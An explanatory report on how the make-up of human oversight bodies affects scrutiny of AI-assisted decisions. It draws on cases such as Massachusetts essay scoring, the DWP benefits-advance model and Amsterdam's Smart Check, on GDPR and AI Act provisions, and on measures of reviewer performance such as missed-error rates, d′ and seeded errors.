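# How the composition of human oversight bodies affects scrutiny of AI-assisted decisions

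## People who review what an AI system proposes

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. One common setting is the AI-assisted decision, in which an AI system proposes a score, label, recommendation or draft, and a person or body can accept, change or reject it. A reviewer is a person assigned to check these proposals. An oversight body is the set of people who check the proposals or the system that makes them, whether they sit on a committee or never meet.

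Massachusetts uses AI to mark essays in its statewide school tests, the MCAS. According to the state education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, trained scorers first mark thousands of essays by hand as examples for the automated scoring engine. In grades 3 to 8, the engine then gives each essay its first score, and human scorers reread 10% of the essays as a check. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and another from a person. School districts receive preliminary results and have a set period to report anything that looks wrong before families receive the final scores.

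*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that this process gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays in 2025. In mid-July, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays and told the principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found one essay off by one point and another off by two. She gave six points out of seven to a third essay, which had received zero. The state's testing contractor then investigated and rescored the affected essays, and DESE blamed the errors on a temporary technical issue.

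If the faulty scores had fallen at random among essays subject to the 10% reread, human scorers would have seen about 140 of them. Boston.com's report does not explain what happened to those, so the scorers may have missed the errors or never been given those essays. Crocker-Roberge suspected that rereading one essay in ten was not enough for results this important.

At the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), by contrast, employees review cases without seeing a proposal from the model. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for those on a low income or out of work, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and a machine-learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, high-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available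 information and approves or declines them. Claimants who are declined can appeal or ask again. The employee does not see the risk rating or learn that a model made the referral, and DWP mixes in control cases so that a referral alone reveals little about the risk.

DWP describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard", but it applies to only some requests. The same record compares flagged requests with others that the department approves automatically. An officer can therefore correct the model when it flags an honest claimant, while a fraudulent request that the model rated as low risk will usually go through unless it is in the control sample or another fraud check catches it.

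### Three kinds of oversight body

The essay scorer and the benefits officer are both frontline reviewers. Each sees one case at a time and decides alone. An institution may employ hundreds of them, but they never compare or combine their judgments.

A panel is a group whose members consider the same proposal and reach one decision on it, such as a hiring committee that goes through an AI-ranked list of candidates together. Two people who score the same essay separately are not a panel, since neither has to persuade the other. Sharing a decision also carries risks. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case with two designated overseers and identified a risk of diffused responsibility, where each person leaves the checking to the other.

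Standing boards and auditors examine the system as a whole, usually using figures that cover many decisions. DWP did this itself in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering a year of requests. The model flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but officers refused the older group's flagged requests at only 0.58 times the younger group's rate. It flagged requests from non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, and officers refused the two groups about equally often. An officer working through files one at a time would have had little chance of noticing either pattern. DWP judged that it could keep using the model but decided to retrain it.

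DWP treats a flag as correct when the officer refuses the payment, so the audit of the model relies on the decisions of the people who check its flags. If officers refused honest claimants too readily, the model would look more accurate than it is. Who the frontline reviewers are therefore matters for the system-level check too.

Outside bodies have looked at the same model. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government departments, discussed it in a report on DWP's accounts, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU and EEA EFTA citizens in the UK, reviewed the fairness assessment with DWP and drew on assurances from other organisations (IMA, 2026).

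Members of the public can also sit on a standing body. In 2023 the Municipality of Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that used 15 data points to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee then checked the label. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) reports that the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, advised on the algorithm's design and use. Openresearch.amsterdam also reports that, after a technical session on the pilot's results and on bias, members of the elected city council agreed to the alderman's decision to stop the pilot. The enforcement employee could correct a label but did not have the mandate to end the pilot.

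Much of the literature classifies oversight by when people step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common version: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The last arrangement can handle large volumes, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late. Boards and auditors usually have this weakness, so few institutions would want to rely on them alone.

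### Why institutions add people

The most obvious reason to have people review an AI system's proposals is that AI systems make mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes people as a fallback when a system fails and as a way to detect inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. People can also apply judgment that the system lacks. In Amsterdam, for example, an employee reading an application could weigh a circumstance that was not recorded in any of the 15 data points the algorithm used.

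Human review also provides accountability, which would be needed even if the system were very accurate. A computer science student who checked AI-given grades in a study by Faas and colleagues said that somebody should be responsible for the grade, "and we can't say it is the AI". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But an institution can make reviewers responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such reviewers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

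*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to see AI used, but only limited evidence that the person reduces the risks. Almost any reviewer can reassure people. A doctor's signature, for example, may comfort a patient whether or not the doctor read the scan. The choice of reviewer matters much more for catching errors and exercising judgment.

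### Missed errors and needless overrides

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong proposal (a missed error) or by rejecting a correct one (a needless override). For example, a scorer might reread the Lowell essay and let the zero stand, or lower a six that the engine had right. Some papers call these failures undercorrection and overcorrection, and a researcher who knows the right answers can measure the rate of each.

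A reviewer can override an AI system's correct proposals or approve its wrong ones, and avoiding one of these errors makes the other more likely. In-Mind describes a hypothetical hospital tool, DocBot, that diagnoses correctly in 90% of cases where doctors manage 80%. If a doctor reviews every diagnosis and substitutes their own whenever the two differ, accuracy falls to 80%, because every final diagnosis is the doctor's. If the doctor approves everything, accuracy stays at 90% and the review adds nothing. The doctor improves on DocBot only by correcting more wrong diagnoses than the number of correct ones they change to wrong ones. Among 100 patients, a doctor who fixed six of DocBot's ten errors but changed four of its ninety correct diagnoses to wrong ones would leave 92 correct. In the research that In-Mind summarises, people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

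Reviewers can trust an AI system's output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an enforcement employee might see the label "research-worthy" and open an investigation without reading the application properly. AI aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an AI system, as when a doctor dismisses a diagnosis from DocBot that they would have taken seriously from a colleague.

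A reviewer's mistake is not enough to establish either tendency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Automation bias would produce that result, but so would careful doctors examining the image again and finding the AI's answer persuasive. A tired scorer may overlook a bad grade without trusting the engine that gave it. And a reviewer who dislikes AI may reject many wrong proposals just by rejecting a large share of all proposals. This is a poor substitute for scrutiny, which means checking a proposal against the evidence before accepting or rejecting it.

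### The same task in different hands

Institutions try to secure scrutiny by giving reviewers authority, information and time. Two bodies equal in all three may still scrutinise decisions differently because their members differ. A body's composition is the mix of attitudes, expertise, values, interests and ties among its members. This report examines how much composition affects scrutiny, and in which direction.

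Faas and colleagues' grading workshops give a first idea of how such differences arise. Twelve people with grading experience, in four groups of three, checked grades that an AI model had given to student answers. Each person had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything but found they didn't have enough time. On reflection, they described other aims. Some wanted to find points that students had not earned. Others wanted to make sure that no student failed because of the AI, or to get through the task quickly by picking answers that were easy or fun to check.

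Two members of one computer science group had the same material and the same time but chose different answers to check. One concentrated on answers to which the AI had given full points, because she or he thought this was most efficient, and felt bad about taking points away. The other looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that a few extra points do a student no harm. A reviewer using the first strategy would never have opened the Lowell essay, which had received a zero, while one using the second would have opened it early but let an inflated grade pass.

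The study is small and was not designed to measure how many wrong grades each strategy caught. The instructions also invited participants to think about different approaches, so some of the variety may come from the exercise. The study is good evidence that people with the same task choose different things to look for, but only tentative evidence of how much this changes the outcome.

People can disagree even about a system's purpose. The Pulitzer Center describes two people involved with Amsterdam's Smart Check who saw the project differently. De Koning saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart saw a risk to welfare recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. Presumably, a board that shared de Koning's view would ask whether the algorithm was accurate and fair enough, and one that shared de Zwart's would ask whether the city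 should be scoring applicants at all.

Interface design, as well as composition, can affect scrutiny, whatever the reviewers' temperament. One psychologist in the grading workshops knew that the task was to oversee the AI but slipped back into ordinary grading because the answers were laid out like an exam. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026) follows eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and distinguishes the features of oversight work that an interface can support from those it cannot.

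A more accurate model leaves reviewers fewer errors to find, and In-Mind reports that people have more trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones as systems become more advanced. Reviewers who go a long time without seeing an error may also get out of the habit of looking. "People stop checking," an academic named DeMatthews told the Austin Chronicle for *Making the Grade*, its article on automated essay scoring in Texas. DeMatthews was expressing a worry about the future, and the state's education agency responded that it regularly compares the engine's scores with human ones and pauses scoring when they diverge.

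Comparing two oversight bodies can therefore show the effect of composition only if both review the same proposals on the same screen. Even then, the design determines which differences between people can have any effect. According to Gaube and colleagues, personal differences matter mainly in how overseers interpret what they see, which depends on their beliefs, experience and sense of the consequences of a mistake, and in whether they are willing to intervene. DWP's officers do not know that a model sent them the file, so their opinion of AI can have little effect on their review, although their opinion of claimants can still affect it.

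## What makes human oversight meaningful

An institution can assign a person to review every decision and still get no scrutiny if that person approves whatever the AI system produces. Legislators and courts have therefore had to decide how much a reviewer must contribute, and researchers have proposed their own definitions of meaningful oversight. Each of these standards limits who can serve as a reviewer, though usually only slightly.

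### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

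Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it does not describe the person whose involvement would take a decision outside the rule. Lawyers generally reject a literal reading, under which a bank could avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each refusal. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK law by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, a symbolic review is not enough, and the reviewer should be competent and act in good time.

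The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. A woman, named only as OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the decisions. The Hesse data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

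The Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it generates a score on which a lender then "draws strongly", according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's note on the ruling. The Court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so the person affected does not have to invoke it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

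Somebody at the bank presumably had the power to lend to OQ despite the score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling to mean that this power makes no difference if the score was decisive. Institutions therefore have a legal reason to care whether their reviewers ever depart from a proposal. But reviewers can scrutinise a score and still follow it closely. If the score were very accurate, lenders who checked every file thoroughly would still refuse nearly everyone who scored badly. A clerk who overturned one refusal in five at random would follow the score less closely without examining anything.

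An advisory tool can come to dominate decisions. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used an algorithm called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their institution should presume that the system is deciding and arrange oversight accordingly.

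Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR, explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling, which brings the test close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. DWP's officers, who decide on benefit advances without seeing the model's risk rating, would probably pass it easily.

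The business-advice site nibusinessinfo's guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reports that most of the key data protection provisions were in force by February 2026, but the meaning of "meaningful" may still change. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines the term, and says the ICO, the data protection regulator, intended to publish new guidance in spring 2026.

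### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act lists what people overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do. This category covers many uses in education, credit scoring, public services, asylum and criminal proceedings. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

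Article 14 concerns the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote the abilities that the system must allow its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

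- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- to remain aware of automation bias
- to interpret the output correctly
- to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority" and to give them the necessary support. If Massachusetts were in the EU, the supplier of its essay-scoring engine would have to make its scores possible to interpret and override, and the state education department would have to find scorers able to do both.

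Formal authority to override a decision may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to change a category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Whether a court would accept the advisers' formal power as "authority" under Article 26(2) is an open question.

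A system in one of the listed fields escapes these duties if its provider concludes from its own assessment that the system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. One ground for this conclusion is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on such a system whatever its provider intended, and that no authority reviews the provider's assessment before the system goes on the market.

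### One party chooses the overseers, another warns them

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but may never meet them. The deployer recruits the overseers, sets their workload and decides what happens when they object, yet Article 26(2), which covers the deployer's duty to assign oversight, does not mention automation bias.

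This split fits poorly with what psychologists believe causes automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, social environment and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls or influences most of the rest. They mention that deployers could test people for susceptibility to bias before selecting them, and could make teams more diverse. Both measures would change the composition of the oversight body, but the Act does not explicitly require either. Both are also general remedies for bias, so it is uncertain how well they would work against automation bias.

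A provider might assume that a warning fulfils its duty. Suppose the maker of a grading system adds a page to the manual about the danger of trusting the system too much. A school authority then hires reviewers who think the system is better than they are, and gives them under 15 seconds per answer, as in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues. Apart from the warning, little in the reviewers' situation encourages them to check the system's work.

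Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should not satisfy the law, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that Articles 14 and 26 should be read together, so that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes. This reading seems reasonable, but deployers cannot rely on it until courts have ruled. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, also criticise how the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of provisions on organisation-level oversight.

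Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind and one wrongly approved proposal seldom proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings reviewers received or check time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions.

The Act does not mention AI aversion, and this omission could also cause problems. A provider anxious to comply might design a system that nudges reviewers towards rejecting its proposals. Reviewers would then miss fewer errors but override more correct proposals, to the detriment of the deployer and the people affected by those decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this, preferring some human error to a transfer of power to machines. Given that preference, a reviewer who distrusts AI looks like a safer appointment than one who trusts it, even if neither checks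 very carefully.

### Gates and switches

The GDPR and the AI Act also assume different roles for the person involved. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by its causal role. A person is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare these roles to a gate and a switch, and use them to define the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" more precisely.

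A computer can wait for a person's approval before it acts, or it can act after 30 seconds unless a person objects. The two screens might look almost identical, but if the reviewer falls asleep, nothing happens in the first case and every proposal goes through in the second. In Massachusetts, the people who score grade 10 essays presumably have the first kind of role, since each essay needs a human score as well as the engine's. Those who reread a tenth of the younger pupils' essays have the second kind, because the engine's score stands unless they object.

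Lawyers often read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve every case, which someone can do with little thought. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. They argue that a person who intervenes rarely but competently may give better protection than one who signs everything. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test it.

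One person can both decide cases and oversee the process, but Baum and Laux see this as a problem for designers to reduce. A benefits officer who has to decide each case to keep the queue moving would be overseeing a process they are part of, which makes it harder to keep a critical distance. An independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation, who looks at patterns across many cases, can partly compensate for this.

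Working with a system for a long time might also weaken a reviewer's independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an AI early-warning system in an intensive care unit and, over time, comes to see danger in the patterns that the system flags. The clinician can still override an alert, but the system has helped shape how they judge risk. If this happens often, an oversight body made up entirely of experienced users will know the system well but judge it somewhat less independently.

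### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Sterz and colleagues offer the definition that comes closest to covering the reviewer's motives. They start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

- "sufficient causal power with regard to the system and its effects", so that the overseer can really change something. A disconnected stop button does not count.
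- "suitable epistemic access to relevant aspects of the situation", which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- self-control, or the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- "fitting intentions for their role". The overseer has to want to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

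Sterz and colleagues illustrate unfitting intentions with a racist who oversees a university's AI admissions system. He understands the system's rankings well, can override them and acts with full self-control, but he uses these abilities to push down applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly. More training in how the system works might only make him better at this. Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible, so he is fully to blame for what he does, even though he is useless as a safeguard.

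Ill will is an extreme case of unfitting intentions, which an employer can also produce in ordinary staff. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia used between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme compared tax records with the income that claimants had reported. In EDPS's account, employees in theory had the power and understanding to override its debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Most of these employees probably did not wish claimants harm, but they wanted to meet their targets and gave claimants little protection.

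Expertise does not solve this problem. When Sterz and colleagues map what influences their four conditions, domain expertise supports causal power and epistemic access but has no direct link to intentions. Conscientiousness, motivation and training can improve intentions, while role conflicts can undermine them. A hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness may face such a conflict when the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. Sterz and colleagues based the mapping on reasoning rather than measurement, and they say that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

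Sterz and colleagues compare their definition with the AI Act and find that Articles 14 and 26(2) reflect causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent in the legal text", because the Act regulates what people do. Its penalties may still push organisations towards compliance.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results and describe three increasingly demanding ways it can reduce harm. People can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They can detect inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In the third, called synergy, people correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that they and the system do better together than either could alone. The doctor who raised DocBot's accuracy from 90% to 92% would achieve synergy, but not one who spoiled as many diagnoses as they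 fixed.

A definition of meaningful oversight based on conditions is useful before a system goes live, because an institution can check whether reviewers have an override button and enough time. A definition based on results is harder to satisfy with token review, but results can also mislead. If a system's proposals are nearly perfect for a year, little harm will occur even if the reviewer approves them all without checking. To credit the reviewer for the low level of harm, the institution would have to know how much would have occurred without them.

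### The qualifications that nobody lists

A deployer could meet all of these legal tests and still have a wide choice of reviewers. Article 26(2) would exclude people without competence, training or authority, but it would allow both a radiologist who believes the software reads scans better than she does and one who thinks the hospital should never have adopted it. Gaube and colleagues' standard would distinguish between them only afterwards, if one had let more harm through than the other.

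Competent people can also disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which an AI system selects candidates for interview from ten women and ten men. Its provider treats the result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the other's. The system picks three women and four men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. One overseer might intervene because the rate is below the threshold, while another with the same training might accept the list because the groups differ by only one candidate. EU non-discrimination law does not bind either of them to the provider's threshold.

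Lawmakers have reasonable grounds for not regulating attitudes and intentions. An inspector can check a reviewer's training record but not their motives. And if the law required "fitting" attitudes, the deployer would probably judge them, and could turn away sceptics as unsuitable. Sterz and colleagues leave "fitting" vague on purpose, so that the definition can adapt to different settings. This makes sense for a philosophical definition, but a deployer that wants compliant reviewers could exploit the vagueness.

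There are even fewer rules on overseers' interests and appointment. Robodebt's staff answered to managers who wanted more notices, and the Polish advisers answered to managers who feared scrutiny. More training would not solve either problem. Laux's proposed principles of institutionalised distrust, which include fixed terms for overseers, address such ties but are not law. A deployer could probably comply with Article 26(2) as it stands by using a team of well-trained overseers who all report to the manager who bought the system.

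## How scrutiny is measured

To find out whether one group of reviewers checks proposals better than another, an institution has to count both missed errors and needless overrides. If it knows which proposals were wrong, it can calculate four basic measures, in which a changed proposal counts as a rejected one:

- missed-error rate = wrong proposals accepted ÷ all wrong proposals
- needless-override rate = correct proposals rejected ÷ all correct proposals
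- accuracy = (wrong proposals rejected + correct proposals accepted) ÷ all proposals
- override rate = all proposals rejected ÷ all proposals

An institution can calculate the override rate without knowing the right answers, which is probably why it appears so often in public debate. The accuracy formula assumes that whoever rejects a wrong proposal then gets the answer right. That is true for a yes-or-no decision, but a scorer who raised the Lowell essay from zero to three would have replaced one wrong score with another.

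Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected (of 100) | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct proposals rejected (of 900) | 90 | 140 | 0 |
| Missed-error rate | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Needless-override rate | 10% | 15.6% | 0% |
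| Override rate | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 78% | 90% |

A and B have the same override rate, so a manager who looked only at that rate would miss that A catches three and a half times as many errors. B does barely better than someone rejecting 16% of the proposals at random, who would reject, on average, 16 wrong ones and 144 correct ones.

### Telling right from wrong, and being quick to object

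Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong proposals from correct ones and their readiness to object. It assumes that each proposal looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects any that look more suspicious than some threshold. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

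Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The response threshold, c, is the point at which the reviewer starts to reject, measured from halfway between the two averages. If H is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects and F is the needless-override rate, then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For reviewer A, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. For reviewer B, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(15.6%) is −1.01, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. A reviewer who rejects at random has a d′ of zero, however often they reject.

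A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. It is about 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so B looks more reluctant to object, even though both reject 160 proposals and B rejects correct proposals more readily than A does. This happens because the halfway point moves when d′ changes, so c is safer to compare between reviewers of similar sensitivity.

If A kept the same d′ but lowered the threshold c to zero, A would reject about 82 wrong proposals and 165 correct ones. The override rate would rise from 16% to 25% and the missed-error rate would fall from 30% to 18%, but A would be no better at telling wrong proposals from correct ones. This matters for choosing reviewers, because a recruit who merely distrusts AI might have a lower c without the higher d′ that knowing the subject well would presumably bring.

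The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among wrong proposals as among correct ones, which may not be true. They also fail when a reviewer catches every error or never objects, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding half a case to each of the four counts.

### What each mistake costs

Accuracy treats a missed error and a needless override as equally bad, and by that measure alone an institution should dismiss both reviewers and accept every proposal. A catches 70 errors and wrongly overrides 90 correct proposals, so A does better than accepting everything if a missed error is more than 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, times as harmful as a needless override. For B the threshold is 140 ÷ 20, or 7. Neither threshold accounts for the reviewer's pay.

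A ratio of 7 is plausible in some jobs. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent man will attack the same woman again. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, officers check discreetly from time to time on women with the lowest scores, while women with the highest may get an alarm button or a guard at the house. Leaving a score wrongly low may therefore lead to a woman's death, whereas wrongly raising one wastes police time. Even a reviewer as poor as B might be worth having, though one like A would be far better.

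The break-even figure also depends on how accurate the AI system is. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong and A's two error rates stayed the same, A would catch 7 errors and wrongly override 99 correct proposals. A missed error would then have to be about 14 times as harmful as a needless override for A's reviews to break even. After an institution upgrades its system, a previously useful reviewer may therefore do more harm than good unless the reviewer objects less readily.

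### Review time, trust and agreement

Institutions often use indicators that are easier to collect. Review time is the easiest, since most software records it. A very short review can be good evidence that the reviewer did not scrutinize the case, because nobody can read a ten-page file in three seconds. But a long review is only weak evidence of scrutiny, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

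Moderately short review times are hard to interpret because experienced people take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct instead of reading it closely. This is quick, and whether it is careless depends on how good the tests are. Developers also did part of their oversight before the agent produced anything, by restricting it or planning the work with it, so timing only the final review would miss that part.

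Measuring scrutiny requires observing what reviewers do, not just asking how much they trust the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and point out that people's behaviour doesn't always match their trust. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and still have to use it. An employer can't learn from a high trust score whether the reviewer accepted the system's correct proposals or its wrong ones.

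Eight of the 22 experiments measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer after first giving their own. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. A and B both agree with the system 84% of the time. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, which does depend on the right answers but doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake.

### Appropriate reliance

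Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following an AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis find three ways of measuring it. Ten of the experiments used what they call the traditional view, which counts accepting wrong advice (a missed error) as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice (a needless override) as under-reliance.

The traditional view does not record what the reviewer would have decided alone. If a scorer accepts a correct grade, the scorer may have recognised that it was correct, or may have had the same grade in mind already. To separate these, another ten experiments used the "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The reviewer first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then decides. Two ratios cover the cases where one of them was right and the other wrong:

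- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the reviewer switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the reviewer keeps a correct answer ÷ cases where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong

For example, suppose a scorer and an essay-scoring engine give different scores to 50 essays. The engine is right about 30 of them, and the scorer switches to its score on 24, so RAIR is 80%. The scorer is right about the other 20 but keeps the original score on only 8, so RSR is 40%. This scorer usually accepts the engine's score when it is right, but also accepts it too often when it is wrong. The final scores are right on 32 of the 50 essays, only two more than if the scorer had always switched.

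Neither ratio includes cases where the reviewer and the AI were both wrong initially. If the scorer and the engine had both given zero to an essay worth six, the pupil would receive a zero, but RAIR and RSR would not change. These ratios are useful for studying how the AI influences a reviewer, but an institution that wants to know how well it protects people should look at the missed-error rate. The remaining approach, the "dominance" view, classifies all the combinations by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Two of the experiments used it.

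RAIR and RSR also require people to give an answer before they see the proposal, which most workplaces do not collect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a procedure with at least two steps, but committing to an answer first probably makes people think harder than they would at work. In 20 of the experiments the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so the results may not carry over to benefits officers or doctors. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise find that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

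All of these measures need a right answer to compare with. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no right answer. A reviewer can reject a draft letter because it contains a false statement or because its tone is slightly cold, and two sensible people may disagree about the tone.

### Seeded errors and blind second reviews

Unlike a researcher running an experiment, an employer usually doesn't know which proposals are wrong, but it can place some that it knows are wrong among the real ones. These are called seeded errors. For example, a school authority could take old essays whose scores several experts have agreed on, attach a wrong score to some of them, and send them to its reviewers with the day's work. The share of these wrong scores that reviewers accept estimates their missed-error rate. If the authority also sends old essays with the correct scores attached,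 it can estimate the needless-override rate and so calculate d′ and c. It must remove all these essays before anyone acts on the results.

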